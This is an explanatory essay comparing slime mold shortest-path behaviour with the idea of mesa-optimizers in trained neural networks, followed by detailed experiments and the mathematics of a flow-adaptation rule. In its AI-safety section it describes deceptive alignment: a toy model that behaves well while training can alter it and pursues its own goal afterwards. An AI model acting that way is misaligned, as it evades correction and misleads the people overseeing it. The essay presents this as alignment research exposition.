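# Optimization without explicit search: slime molds and learned optimizers in neural networks

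## What do optimization, search and mesa-optimizer mean?

Optimization is any process that pushes a quantity up or down, such as the cost of a delivery round or the error of a weather forecast. In computer science, this usually means search, in which a program goes through options, scores them and keeps the best. Some natural systems get similar results without searching. *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mold that grows as a web of tubes, can settle along the shortest path between two pieces of food, although no part of it compares paths. Whether a system searches matters for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, because an influential account of how a trained system might pursue the wrong goal assumes that it does.

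Three routes lead from A to B, and the task is to find the shortest. One way is to list the routes, add up the segments of each to get totals of 2, 3 and 6 meters, and choose the 2-meter route. This is explicit search, which means generating or representing candidate options, scoring them against an objective and selecting by score. The objective here is route length. More generally, an objective is a quantity that a process raises or lowers, whether or not anything in the system represents it.

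The other way is to connect A and B with tubes of 2, 3 and 6 meters and pump fluid through them at a steady total rate of one unit. Each tube has a conductivity, D, which measures how easily fluid passes, and the fluid divides among the tubes in proportion to D divided by length. A tube widens while its flow, Q, exceeds its conductivity, and narrows while its flow is lower. Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, write this as dD/dt = |Q| − D, a rule that biologists had proposed to describe the slime mold.

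Suppose all three tubes start with a conductivity of 1/3. The 2-meter tube then carries 1/2 of the fluid, the 3-meter tube 1/3 and the 6-meter tube 1/6. The short tube widens and the long tube narrows, while the middle tube stays the same because its flow equals its conductivity. Once each conductivity has changed to match its tube's flow, the short tube has a conductivity of 1/2 and carries more of the fluid than before. The middle tube's share drops from 1/3 to 2/7, so it starts to narrow too. After ten such rounds, the 2-meter tube has more than 98% of the total conductivity.

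No part of the network adds up the length of a route or ranks one route against another. Each tube runs on local feedback, a rule by which each part changes according to conditions at that part only. The tubes affect one another only through the fluid they share. In a maze, a single tube belongs to many routes and no part of the network represents a whole route, so the tubes can't be considered a list of candidates, as three separate tubes could. Bonifaci and colleagues describe the computation as fully distributed. Distributed optimization is optimization produced by many parts under local feedback, with no part that holds the candidates, the scores or the objective. Someone who saw only the final answer could not tell whether explicit search or distributed optimization had produced it.

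### Neural networks and training

The AI systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, builds one up from single neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, until the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or a move in a game. A recurrent network also carries activations over from one time step to the next, so a computation can continue beyond one pass through the layers.

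To train a network, programmers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are bad, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower it. Hanada compares this to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in total darkness by repeatedly putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, and stopping it. Each step changes each weight θ to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the loss in the direction of that weight, and ε is a small step size. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls every time, but the ball may come to rest in a local dip short of the lowest point. The programmers specify only what counts as a good output, and gradient descent finds weights that produce such outputs by whatever internal means.

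Those means could include explicit search. Layers of very simple neurons can reproduce any logic circuit, as Hanada shows by building one out of threshold units. In principle, then, a network can run any program that a computer can run, including one that lists routes and picks the shortest. The program would run in the activations, which change with every input, while the weights that encode it normally stay fixed after training. The existence of such weights does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

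### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the vocabulary that AI safety researchers still use for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function the system represents explicitly. This definition excludes processes that happen outside the system, do not involve search, or use no explicit objective.

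Because the process must be internal, a thing that merely has useful effects doesn't qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so. Its designer did the optimizing, by looking through possible shapes for one that would hold water. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. The post argues against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. By that standard, a person's liver optimizes the person's bank balance, since a dead person earns nothing. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against an algorithm's source code without running it, because one purpose of such a definition is to warn people against running dangerous optimizers. When reviewing the post later, Filan knew of no definition that had achieved this.

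In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason to define optimizers by their internal structure. Two models can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for options that serve an objective and the other follows a collection of rules of thumb. A definition based on behavior in training puts them in the same class, yet they may behave very differently in a new situation. Such a definition also makes it hard to estimate how often training will produce an optimizer, because gradient descent favors some internal structures over others, and we can't tell whether it favors optimizers without knowing what structure they have.

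Search covers more than the route example might suggest. A program that looks ahead through possible chess moves is clearly searching, and Hubinger and colleagues also count gradient descent as a search through possible weights, even though it holds only one set of weights at a time and improves that set step by step. In both cases, a score directs each step. A lookup table has no such score, so it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition, even if its behavior exactly matches an optimizer's. On AXRP, Hubinger imagined a table that stores, for every situation, the action an optimizer would have chosen. It would be enormous, because it would have to list every case, and fast, because it would have nothing left to work out.

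The last requirement, an explicit objective, distinguishes the objective a system uses from the one an observer would ascribe to it, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective. An observer can ascribe a behavioral objective even to a bottle cap by defining the objective as behaving like a bottle cap, but that is useless. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Its behavioral objective was plainly to win. Hubinger guessed that it contained many rules of thumb, perhaps a little search, and no coherent objective of its own, but said this was only a guess because nobody had tools good enough to check.

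The program that lists routes meets all three requirements. Unlike a bottle cap, the slime mold's tubes contain a process that works out the answer afresh for each layout. But they do not search in the 2019 sense, because no score for the whole network directs any step and nothing in the tubes represents route length as the quantity to reduce.

### Two optimizers, two objectives

When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the quantity it optimizes, such as the loss or a reward, the base objective. They call the model a mesa-optimizer and its own objective the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level below instead of one above. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running an optimization algorithm and does not imply a smaller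 agent inside it.

Nobody writes down the mesa-objective. The base optimizer adjusts the weights according to how well the model's outputs score on the base objective, and those outputs depend on what the model's internal search selects by the mesa-objective. Training never compares the two objectives directly, so any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs in training is good enough, and there may be many.

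For example, suppose programmers reward a model for reaching the door of each maze, and every door in training is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places. The model may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red object. It may also get lost, which is a failure of ability unrelated to its objective.

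Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective is the inner alignment problem. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers intended. In the maze, the programmers might be right to reward reaching doors and still get a model that seeks red things.

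Their best-known illustration is human evolution, which they offer only as a loose analogy. Evolution roughly selects organisms for spreading their genes. It produced human brains, which search for plans, but those plans serve goals such as food, comfort and company. These goals fit well enough with reproduction among early humans, but they now lead some people to decide against having children, which is a poor result by the standard of spreading genes.

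### Why a mismatch could be dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues worried about a model whose abilities carry over to an unfamiliar situation while its objective does not match the intended one. A model that fails at everything there is less serious and usually easy to notice. Search makes the mismatch worse because it looks for whatever scores highest, including actions that nobody foresaw. They imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training it does what its makers want. Later, given the chance, it scatters the dust back over the floor so that it can sweep again. If a more capable system were acting on the real world, the corresponding action could be extreme, and the programmers might not even have intended to build something that optimizes. On AXRP, Hubinger emphasized errors that happen too fast or go too far for anyone to correct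 afterwards. More training on each new case does not remove that risk, because the model has to act before anyone can train it on the outcome.

The most extreme possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective performs well in training because poor performance would lead training to change that objective. In the paper's toy example, a model moves on a small grid for five runs, and training can alter it only after the first two. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If the model goes to B on the first run, training changes it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B for the remaining runs, it reaches B three times. A search over plans for all five runs would therefore pick good behavior during training and defection afterwards.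 The model would need, among other things, an objective that extends beyond the current run and some grasp of how training works. In 2019 the authors did not think any existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimizer.

If a harmful model contains an explicit objective, good enough tools for examining networks might find it before anyone uses the model. Even in the best case, the findings would need careful interpretation. Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Hubinger the example of a program in which a variable named for utility holds the length of a path, and the function named as the maximizer actually minimizes. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that the program seeks the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the one the mechanism serves, so the tools have to show how the parts work together and not just what they seem to represent.

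All of this assumes that the network contains an objective to find. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges the assumption in a footnote, which says that the ultimate concern is optimization toward some coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to make such an objective likely. It considers this reasonable but leaves open whether search is either necessary or sufficient. A slime mold's tubes are a reason to take the footnote seriously, because they minimize route length with no score to guide them and no stored objective. A neural network that did the same with a more consequential quantity would not be a mesa-optimizer by the paper's 2019 definition, and a tool built to find its objective would find nothing. It remains an open question whether such a network would be any less dangerous and, if not, what people should look for inside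 it.

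## How well do slime molds solve path and network problems?

*Physarum polycephalum* spends most of its life as a plasmodium, a single cell with millions of nuclei and no nervous system. It creeps over dead wood, engulfing bacteria and yeasts. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on its behavior, reports that one plasmodium can cover 900 square centimeters and move at up to 5 centimeters an hour. A piece cut from a plasmodium reorganizes within minutes into a working plasmodium, so the body probably doesn't depend on a control center.

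The tubes have gel walls and are filled with liquid. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* (Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki, 2017) describes how the walls contract rhythmically and push the liquid back and forth, with a period of about two minutes. The liquid carries nutrients and chemical signals. The tubes widen and shrink more slowly, over 10 to 20 minutes, and the whole network can change its layout in a few hours.

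A plasmodium that has found two pieces of food needs to cover them with as much of its body as possible while staying in one piece. A short tube between the pieces of food keeps it connected and leaves more of its body free to feed. Reid thinks this trade-off has led to strong natural selection for finding short paths.

### Four routes through a maze

The best-known test of this ability is in *Intelligence: Maze-Solving by an Amoeboid Organism* by Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000). They cut a maze about 4 centimeters across out of plastic film and laid it on agar, a moist jelly. *Physarum* avoids dry plastic, so it stays in the corridors. They placed small pieces of plasmodium around the maze, and the pieces grew and merged into one organism that filled every corridor. They then put blocks of agar containing ground oats at the two ends. After four hours, the parts in dead ends had shrunk,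 and tubes ran along every possible route between the blocks. After another four hours, one thick tube was left.

The maze splits into two branches at two places, which makes four routes. At one split, the shorter branch made the path about 22% shorter, and the tube always formed along it. At the other, the difference was only about 2%, and tubes formed about equally often in each branch. Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth explained that tubes meander enough to cancel a 2% difference.

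"Always" here means whenever a tube formed. In *Maze-solving by an Amoeboid Organism*, a guide for students who want to repeat the experiment, Whyte counts 14 trials out of 19 in which the organism took the shortest or second-shortest route. The other five are presumably the trials that the original results list as forming no tube. The 14 tubes are still good evidence, because if the two unequal branches had been equally likely, all 14 would have taken the shorter one in only about one in 16,000 such experiments.

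A later paper from Nakagaki's laboratory, *Current reinforcement model reproduces center-in-center vein trajectory of Physarum polycephalum* (Akita, Schenz and colleagues, 2017), points out that the 22% advantage exists only because tubes cut corners. If they turned at right angles in the middle of each corridor, the two branches would be equally long. The organism therefore has to find a good line within the corridors as well as a good sequence of corridors. When Akita and colleagues repeated the experiment, tubes often settled on longer routes. The result varied with how much the tubes meandered and with the amounts of organism and food.

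When *Physarum* chooses between two paths, the ratio of their lengths seems to matter more than the absolute difference. Reid describes an experiment by Mori and Koaze in which *Physarum* could connect two pieces of food by a short or a long route around a circular arena. It preferred the short route, and changing the arena's size did not affect this preference.

The maze experiment did not test exploration, because the plasmodium filled the maze before any food was added. It already occupied every route, and it then withdrew from corridors until one route remained. A rat at the entrance of a maze has a different problem, since it does not know where the corridors lead.

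Other experiments start the organism in one place and put food in another, but then its surroundings may determine much of the route. In one that Reid describes, Adamatzky put food at the center of a circular maze whose walls went down into the agar, so chemicals from the food could spread only along the corridors. Diffusion would then create a gradient along the shortest path, and a plasmodium could follow that path simply by moving toward higher concentrations.

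### A path that avoids light

An open space has far more than four routes. In *Minimum-risk path finding by an adaptive amoebal network*, Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) let plasmodia cover a 1 by 2 centimeter rectangle and put food at opposite corners. In uniform darkness or uniform light, the tube between the two pieces of food was roughly straight. When the researchers lit only part of the rectangle, the tube bent at the edge of the lit area, much as a ray of light bends when it enters glass. This made the tube longer overall but left less of it in the light, which harms *Physarum*. The tube bent more when the light was brighter.

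The researchers also checked whether the bend was the right size. In a separate experiment, they measured how much faster the body thinned in light than in darkness, and used this ratio as the risk of each millimeter of lit path relative to dark path. Under the strongest light the ratio was about 2.1, so 1 millimeter in the light counted as 2.1 in the dark. A second measure, based on crawling speed, put it at about 1.6. In strong light, the observed path was close to the path that minimizes total risk under either measure. It was less close in weak light. However, the observed path is an average of about ten trials, and individual tubes varied quite a lot.

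Nakagaki and colleagues note that the usual mathematical method for such a problem amounts to picking the best of all possible paths. They state that the plasmodium does not do this, and they support the claim with a model in which tubes adjust to their own flow and a similar bend appears. The model proves only that the organism could manage without explicit search, and physiological evidence is needed to show that it actually does.

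### The Tokyo rail network

With more than two pieces of food, the organism has to build a network. Nakagaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2004), in *Obtaining multiple separate food sources*, put food at the three corners of a triangle, and the tubes often came close to the shortest network connecting all three. But the shortest network is fragile, because any single break cuts it in two. A transport network usually needs some spare links, and once these are allowed, no single network is obviously best.

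In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues compared networks grown by *Physarum* with the rail network engineers built around Tokyo. They laid out 36 food sources in the positions of cities around Tokyo and put a plasmodium at Tokyo's position. Over about 26 hours, it spread across most of the available land and then thinned out into tubes between the food sources. In some trials, the researchers shone light on the areas that stood for high ground, lakes and sea, so that the organism faced some of the same obstacles as the railway.

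They compared 21 of these networks with the real one, using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that connects all the cities, as a baseline. They measured cost as total length, and travel distance as the average shortest trip between two cities, both relative to that tree. For fault tolerance, they calculated how often the failure of a single link would isolate part of the network.

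| | Rail network | Slime mold networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (spanning tree = 1) | about 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Average travel distance (spanning tree = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Single faults that isolate some part | 4% | 14 ± 4% with light as terrain; 20 ± 13% without |

The slime mold's network matched the railway on travel distance with slightly less total length, but its fault tolerance was clearly worse. A random break was three to five times as likely to disconnect part of the slime mold's network as part of the railway, although Tero and colleagues call the railway only marginally more resilient. They add that spare links can also protect a network when several links fail at once, a benefit their measure does not include.

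It is also unclear how good the railway is. Tero and colleagues say that most transport networks grew up without clear global design principles, so matching one does not mean that a network is close to the best possible. Their tuned computer simulation balanced fault tolerance and cost better than either the railway or the organism. The experiment does show that *Physarum* can connect 36 points without a plan, in a network that is a sensible compromise and has some redundancy.

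### How the body coordinates itself

Each small patch of a plasmodium contracts and relaxes rhythmically, using the same kind of proteins that contract human muscle. Food speeds up the rhythm and softens the body nearby, so liquid flows toward it. Light and some salts stiffen the body and hold back the flow. Neighboring patches are physically connected, and each tends to pull the others into its own rhythm, so a change at one end of the organism travels to the other as a wave of contractions, even though each patch responds only to local feedback.

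According to Reid, these waves also reshape the network. Tubes aligned with the direction of a wave carry more liquid and thicken, while tubes that run across it carry less and decay. Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth had already suggested interacting rhythms as a possible mechanism in their follow-up to the maze experiment, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001).

A chemical signal is probably involved as well. Reid describes work by Alim and colleagues on a substance that travels with the liquid and strengthens the contractions where it arrives. Stronger contractions move more liquid, which carries the substance further. Nobody had identified the substance when Reid wrote, but the most likely candidates were calcium and ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. This signal can explain only attraction, because repellents make the body stiffer. Reid expects that the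 organism uses both the waves and the chemical.

Tube widths also work as a form of memory. Kramar and Alim found that tubes near food widen, while tubes that are far away or lead in other directions shrink. The widened tubes affect how the organism responds when it later meets food in the same direction. The widths that record where the food was also direct the flow, so the organism doesn't need a separate part to retrieve this information.

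These mechanisms are not yet a complete theory. Meyer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a full explanation from basic physics was not yet possible. Roper, Zhu and colleagues report some progress in a conference talk, *Optimal, self-organized, behaviors in the living plasmodial network, Physarum polycephalum*. They ranked a network's possible flow patterns by how well they move liquid over long distances, and found that real plasmodia use a small number of efficient patterns. Efficient transport emerges if the plasmodium simply responds to its internal pressures.

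### Escaping from a light trap

Most experiments record only where the tubes end up, but Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*, followed what happens before that. They put 32 starved plasmodia in small dark areas surrounded by blue light, which *Physarum* strongly avoids. The dark areas had five shapes, including a hexagon, a triangle and a star. With no food anywhere, the organisms had a reason to leave but no scent to guide them.

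Each plasmodium filled its trap, then pushed small protrusions into the light around almost the whole edge and withdrew most of them. Eventually one protrusion kept growing and much of the body followed it out, usually near a corner and along the longest axis of the shape. In the hexagon that Schick and colleagues analyzed most closely, the exploration lasted about an hour and a half. During that time the waves of contraction kept changing direction. About 20 minutes before the escape, the waves settled close to the direction the organism left in.

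This resembles search more than the maze experiment does, because the organism tries several directions and keeps one. But Schick and colleagues explain the choice without assuming that the organism records how each attempt went. In their account, the body's shape makes one pattern of contractions better than the others at moving liquid, and once the organism settles into that pattern, enough pressure builds to push it across the light.

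The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence for the escapes themselves. The researchers' model of a plain hexagon favored a different direction, and it matched the observed escape only after they added a large hole that was present in that plasmodium's network. Adding the hole was reasonable, but the detailed match still rests on one organism.

### Harder mazes

A maze with four routes is easy. Reid and Beekman used a much larger one based on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Each junction stands for an arrangement of the disks, and each corridor for a legal move. More than 32,000 routes lead from one end to the other.

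*Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* (Ma, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) shows an example in which *Physarum* filled this maze and, 12 hours after the food was added, had tubes only on the shortest path. But according to Reid, in the experiments as a whole the organism found a minimal path only occasionally and often built a longer network.

Reid and Beekman then changed the layout of the maze. Many plasmodia withdrew from it completely, then flowed back in and built new connections. Their new networks always had minimal length, which is surprising because the plasmodia had struggled with the first maze. Reid suggests that they were avoiding the slime they had left behind, which may have steered them toward better routes. Ants in the same maze converge on a solution more reliably but adapt less well when the maze changes. Reid attributes this to their stronger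 reliance on positive feedback, in which a trail with more ants attracts still more ants.

Slime trails can help in simpler settings too. A plasmodium leaves slime wherever it goes and normally avoids ground that already has slime on it, so the trail serves as an external record of where it has been. In one experiment, the organism had to escape a U-shaped trap to reach food. It did much better on clean agar than on agar that researchers had coated with slime, where it could not distinguish its own trail.

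The same habit of avoiding ground already covered in slime becomes a handicap in more complicated mazes. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues tested small plasmodia in mazes with long dead ends and found no benefit from the trails. A plasmodium that had gone the wrong way had to turn back across its own slime.

Some of the more striking claims about *Physarum* concern very small problems. *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes using it on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The organism changed its shape to avoid light, and its final shape represented a tour. The time it took to reach a reasonably good tour grew only linearly as the number of cities rose from four to eight. But eight cities allow only 2,520 round trips, which a computer can check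 almost instantly, and a trend over such a small range is weak evidence of what would happen with 50 cities.

### Choices between foods

Feeding experiments give some idea of how slime molds weigh their options. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) used a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with two slot machines has to decide how long to try both before sticking with the one that seems to pay better. They placed a plasmodium between two strips of agar with different amounts of food along them, and it could extend into both.

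The researchers compared the slime mold's behavior with ten rules. The best match was a rule of moderate complexity, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. After six rewards on the left and three on the right, for example, the organism would explore to the left with a probability of two thirds. The best possible strategy also takes into account what further exploration might reveal. The matching rule does almost as well, and it needs no central calculation, because each part of the body can reinforce its own growth where it finds food.

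*Physarum* can also do well when no single option is right. Dussutour and colleagues offered it 11 foods, none of which had its ideal ratio of protein to carbohydrate. It spread over several of them, and the combination came close to that ratio.

A result from Latty and Beekman is harder to reconcile with the idea that the organism maximizes something. They gave plasmodia two options that differed in food concentration and brightness, balanced so that the organisms showed no preference. When they added a third, worse option, the preference between the first two shifted.

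If the organism gave each option a fixed score and took the highest, adding a bad third option would not change its choice. The result therefore counts against fixed scoring and fits a process in which the options compete for the same body. It does not rule out explicit search, because animals with brains make similar mistakes.

### Does it solve optimization problems?

Slime molds do not reliably find the best answer to path and network problems. A standard shortest-path program always finds the shortest route through a maze, while *Physarum* sometimes misses it even when there are only four routes.

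There is good evidence that when a plasmodium already covers the space between two pieces of food and one connection is clearly shorter or safer than the others, it usually ends up with a good connection. The light experiment is especially strong evidence because the researchers measured the risk separately and then predicted the path from it. The evidence is weaker for larger mazes and for networks like Tokyo's, where nobody has shown how far the results are from the best possible.

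It is also hard to name one quantity that the organism always optimizes. Schick, Kramar and Alim (2024), in *Dynamic cost allocation allows network-forming forager to switch between search strategies*, filmed 16 plasmodia foraging for about two days and saw each switch among three body shapes. One was a dense, nearly stationary mesh that took a lot of resources to build but little energy to pump liquid through. Another was a fast-moving form with a few thick tubes, which took about a quarter of the resources to build but roughly four times as much energy, or more, to run. The third fell in between. Theories of optimal transport networks usually predict a single best shape for a given set of building and pumping requirements, but these organisms kept changing shape even on plain agar with no food.

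In the maze and light experiments, the researchers chose the food, walls and lighting, which largely determined the problem *Physarum* appeared to solve. Saying that it "solves optimization problems" fairly describes what often happens under those conditions. This does not mean that it has a general method for finding the best answer, or that it is always trying to shorten its tubes.

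## How does a local rule pick out the shortest path?

Liquid moves through a *Physarum* tube at about a millimeter per second and drags on the walls. *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2007) suggests that this drag stretches and lines up the protein fibers in the wall, widening the tube. A wider tube resists the flow less, so more liquid enters and widens it further. The evidence for this feedback was only qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, and left a lot of freedom in choosing equations. The simplest version of the model is the rule from the three-tube example, dD/dt = |Q| − D, and mathematicians have since proved that it finds the shortest path in any network.

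### The flow model

The model represents the organism as a graph, a set of junctions connected by tubes. Each tube has a fixed length L and a conductivity D that can change. Liquid enters at one piece of food and leaves at the other, at a steady rate of one unit. In the real organism, the liquid flows back and forth, but Tero and colleagues got essentially the same results when they made the inflow alternate quickly.

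Every junction has a pressure, p. The flow through a tube from junction u to junction v is

Q = D(p_u − p_v)/L.

Doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow through a tube, and doubling the tube's length halves it. In a smooth round tube, the conductivity D is proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so doubling the width makes D 16 times larger. This makes it misleading to call D the "diameter", as some papers do.

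Liquid can't pile up at a junction, so whatever flows in must flow out, except at the two pieces of food, where one unit enters the network at one and leaves at the other. This gives one equation for each junction. Once the pressure at the exit is set to zero, the equations determine all the other pressures and therefore all the flows.

The last part of the model is the adaptation rule, where the vertical bars mean that only the size of the flow matters, not its direction. If a tube has no flow, its conductivity decays at a rate of 1, falling to about 37% of its starting value in one unit of time. A simulation calculates the pressures and flows from the current conductivities, changes each conductivity slightly, and repeats.

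Dead ends disappear first. Liquid that entered one would have no way out, so nothing flows there and the tube withers. In the maze that Tero and colleagues simulated, the dead ends were gone by time 5, when a tube without flow has less than 1% of its conductivity left. The remaining routes then compete, much as they did in the real maze experiment. The researchers also grew a T-shaped plasmodium and put food at two of its three ends, and the branch without food quickly vanished.

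### Two tubes

Suppose two competing tubes connect the same two points. Their lengths are 1 and 2, and both start with a conductivity of 0.5. The liquid divides in proportion to D/L, which is 0.5 for the short tube and 0.25 for the long one, so the flows are 2/3 and 1/3. The short tube's conductivity therefore grows at a rate of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the long tube's shrinks at the same rate. The two conductivities always add up to 1.

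This shows only how the process starts. To see where it leads, write Δ for the pressure difference between the two ends. Each tube's flow is DΔ/L, and dividing the adaptation rule by D gives

(1/D) dD/dt = Δ/L − 1.

The left side is the rate at which ln D, the natural logarithm of D, changes. Multiplying by L turns the equation into

L d(ln D)/dt = Δ − L.

Both tubes have the same Δ, so it cancels when the long tube's equation is subtracted from the short tube's:

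d/dt (L₁ ln D₁ − L₂ ln D₂) = L₂ − L₁.

When the tubes have lengths 1 and 2, ln D₁ − 2 ln D₂ keeps rising by exactly 1 per unit of time. The short tube's conductivity never exceeds 1, so the endless rise must come from the long tube's conductivity falling toward zero. Bonifaci and colleagues trace this argument to the mathematicians Miyaji and Ohnishi.

| Time | D, short tube | D, long tube | Pressure difference |
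|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 1.210 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.228 | 1.129 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 1.029 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.002 |

The last column explains how fast the long tube's conductivity declines. Once nearly all the liquid flows through the short tube, Δ is close to L₁. The long tube's equation then becomes (1/D₂) dD₂/dt = L₁/L₂ − 1, so its conductivity decays at a rate of 1 − L₁/L₂, or 1/2 here. By time 10 it is near 0.005.

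A head start for the long tube only delays the outcome. If the short tube began with a conductivity of 0.01 and the long one with 0.99, they would be level after about 5.3 units of time, and the short tube would then take over as before. The long tube alone is an equilibrium, because its flow and conductivity are both 1. But Δ is then 2, so even a trace of conductivity in the short tube would grow at a rate of L₂/L₁ − 1 = 1. The short tube fails to take over only if its conductivity is exactly zero, because it then carries no liquid and cannot grow.

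As long as the conductivities add up to 1, the pressure difference Δ is an average of the tubes' lengths (the harmonic mean, weighted by conductivity). Tubes shorter than this average grow and longer ones shrink. As the shorter tubes grow, the average falls, and a tube that was once short enough to grow may start to shrink. With tubes of 2, 3 and 6 meters and equal conductivities, the average starts at exactly 3 meters, so the 3-meter tube stays the same at first and then shrinks as the average falls.

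### Near-ties

Now suppose the lengths are 1 and 1.02. The longer tube's conductivity still decays toward zero, but its final decay rate is 1 − 1/1.02, or about 0.02 instead of 0.5. The conductivity is still 0.45 at time 10, and it takes about 270 units of time to reach 0.005, compared with about 10 when the longer tube was twice the length of the shorter one.

In the simulated maze, the competing branches differed in length by 7% at one split and 5% at the other. The linear rule kept the shorter branch at both splits whatever the starting conductivities, but it converged more slowly than the other growth rules Tero and colleagues tried.

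*Physarum* showed no preference at the 2% split in the real maze, perhaps because it ran out of time. If one unit of the model's time were 20 minutes, a rough guess, the eight-hour experiment would last 24 units. By then, two tubes that started equal would have 62% and 38% of the total conductivity. Random differences between plasmodia could easily hide a preference this weak.

Slow settling doesn't explain the whole result, though. In this calculation both tubes are still substantial after eight hours, but the organism had usually reduced them to one. Something must have broken the tie, perhaps the meandering that the experimenters suggested. Or real tubes may grow more steeply with flow than the linear rule assumes, so that whichever tube starts out wider survives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

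### From two tubes to any network

An earlier paper, *Physarum solver* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2006), ran the linear rule on a map of US interstate highways and found the shortest route from Seattle to Houston. Simulations like this suggested that the rule works in general, but the argument for two tubes doesn't carry over directly, because on a road map most tubes belong to many routes and the pressures at their ends differ from tube to tube.

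Even the direction of flow can be hard to predict. If a cross-tube joins the midpoints of two side-by-side routes, liquid may flow through it either way, depending on the conductivities of the other four tubes. Bonifaci and colleagues found a case in which the flow reverses twice before the network settles.

They nevertheless proved that the rule works for every network. The theorem requires that

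- the tubes have fixed, positive lengths,
- every tube starts with a conductivity above zero,
- one unit of liquid enters at one point and leaves at another, and
- every tube follows the linear rule.

If there is a single shortest path, the conductivity of every tube on it approaches 1 and that of every other tube approaches 0. If several paths tie for shortest, the liquid eventually flows only along those paths. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the division of flow among them eventually stops changing. The results hold for a network of any shape and for any starting conductivities, as long as none is zero. An earlier argument by Miyaji and Ohnishi covered only certain networks that can be drawn without any tubes crossing.

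The proof starts with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path a dynamical system takes until the system settles. The function is used only in the proof and plays no part in how the tubes adapt. Its first term is the sum of each tube's length times its conductivity, a rough measure of the material in the network, divided by the conductivity of the network's narrowest bottleneck. This bottleneck is the set of tubes with the least total conductivity that separates the entrance from the exit. The second term is a correction that is zero when the tubes at the entrance have a total conductivity of 1. Several simpler quantities fall steadily for parallel tubes, but simulations showed that they can rise in other networks. The researchers report that they found the right function through analysis, extensive simulation and guessing.

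This quantity keeps falling unless every tube's conductivity matches its flow. Since it can't go below zero, the mismatches must shrink to zero. A tube that still carries liquid then has D = |Q|, so by the flow equation the pressure drop along it must equal its length. Adding up the drops along a route that carries liquid gives that route's length. The pressure difference between the entrance and the exit therefore approaches the length of some route, though not necessarily the shortest.

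To rule out the others, Bonifaci and colleagues reuse the logarithms from the two-tube case. They add up L ln D over the tubes of the shortest path, which has length L*. This sum changes at a rate of at least Δ − L*, where Δ is the pressure difference across the whole network. If Δ settled at the length of a longer route, the sum would grow without limit. That is impossible, because no tube ever carries more than one unit, so no conductivity can stay much above 1. Δ must therefore approach L*. A longer route would need a pressure difference equal to its own length to keep carrying liquid, and L* is less than that, so the route dries up.

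The paper also calculates how fast the losing tubes fade, assuming that flows eventually stop reversing, which nobody had proved for all networks. A detour that leaves the shortest path and rejoins it decays at a rate of 1 − (length of the stretch it bypasses)/(length of the detour), the same formula as for two tubes. Suppose the shortest path is 100 meters long, and a 4-meter detour bypasses a 2-meter stretch of it. The two complete routes differ by only 2%, but the detour fades at a rate of 1/2. A detour fades slowly only when it is almost as short as the stretch it bypasses.

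### How far the theorem reaches

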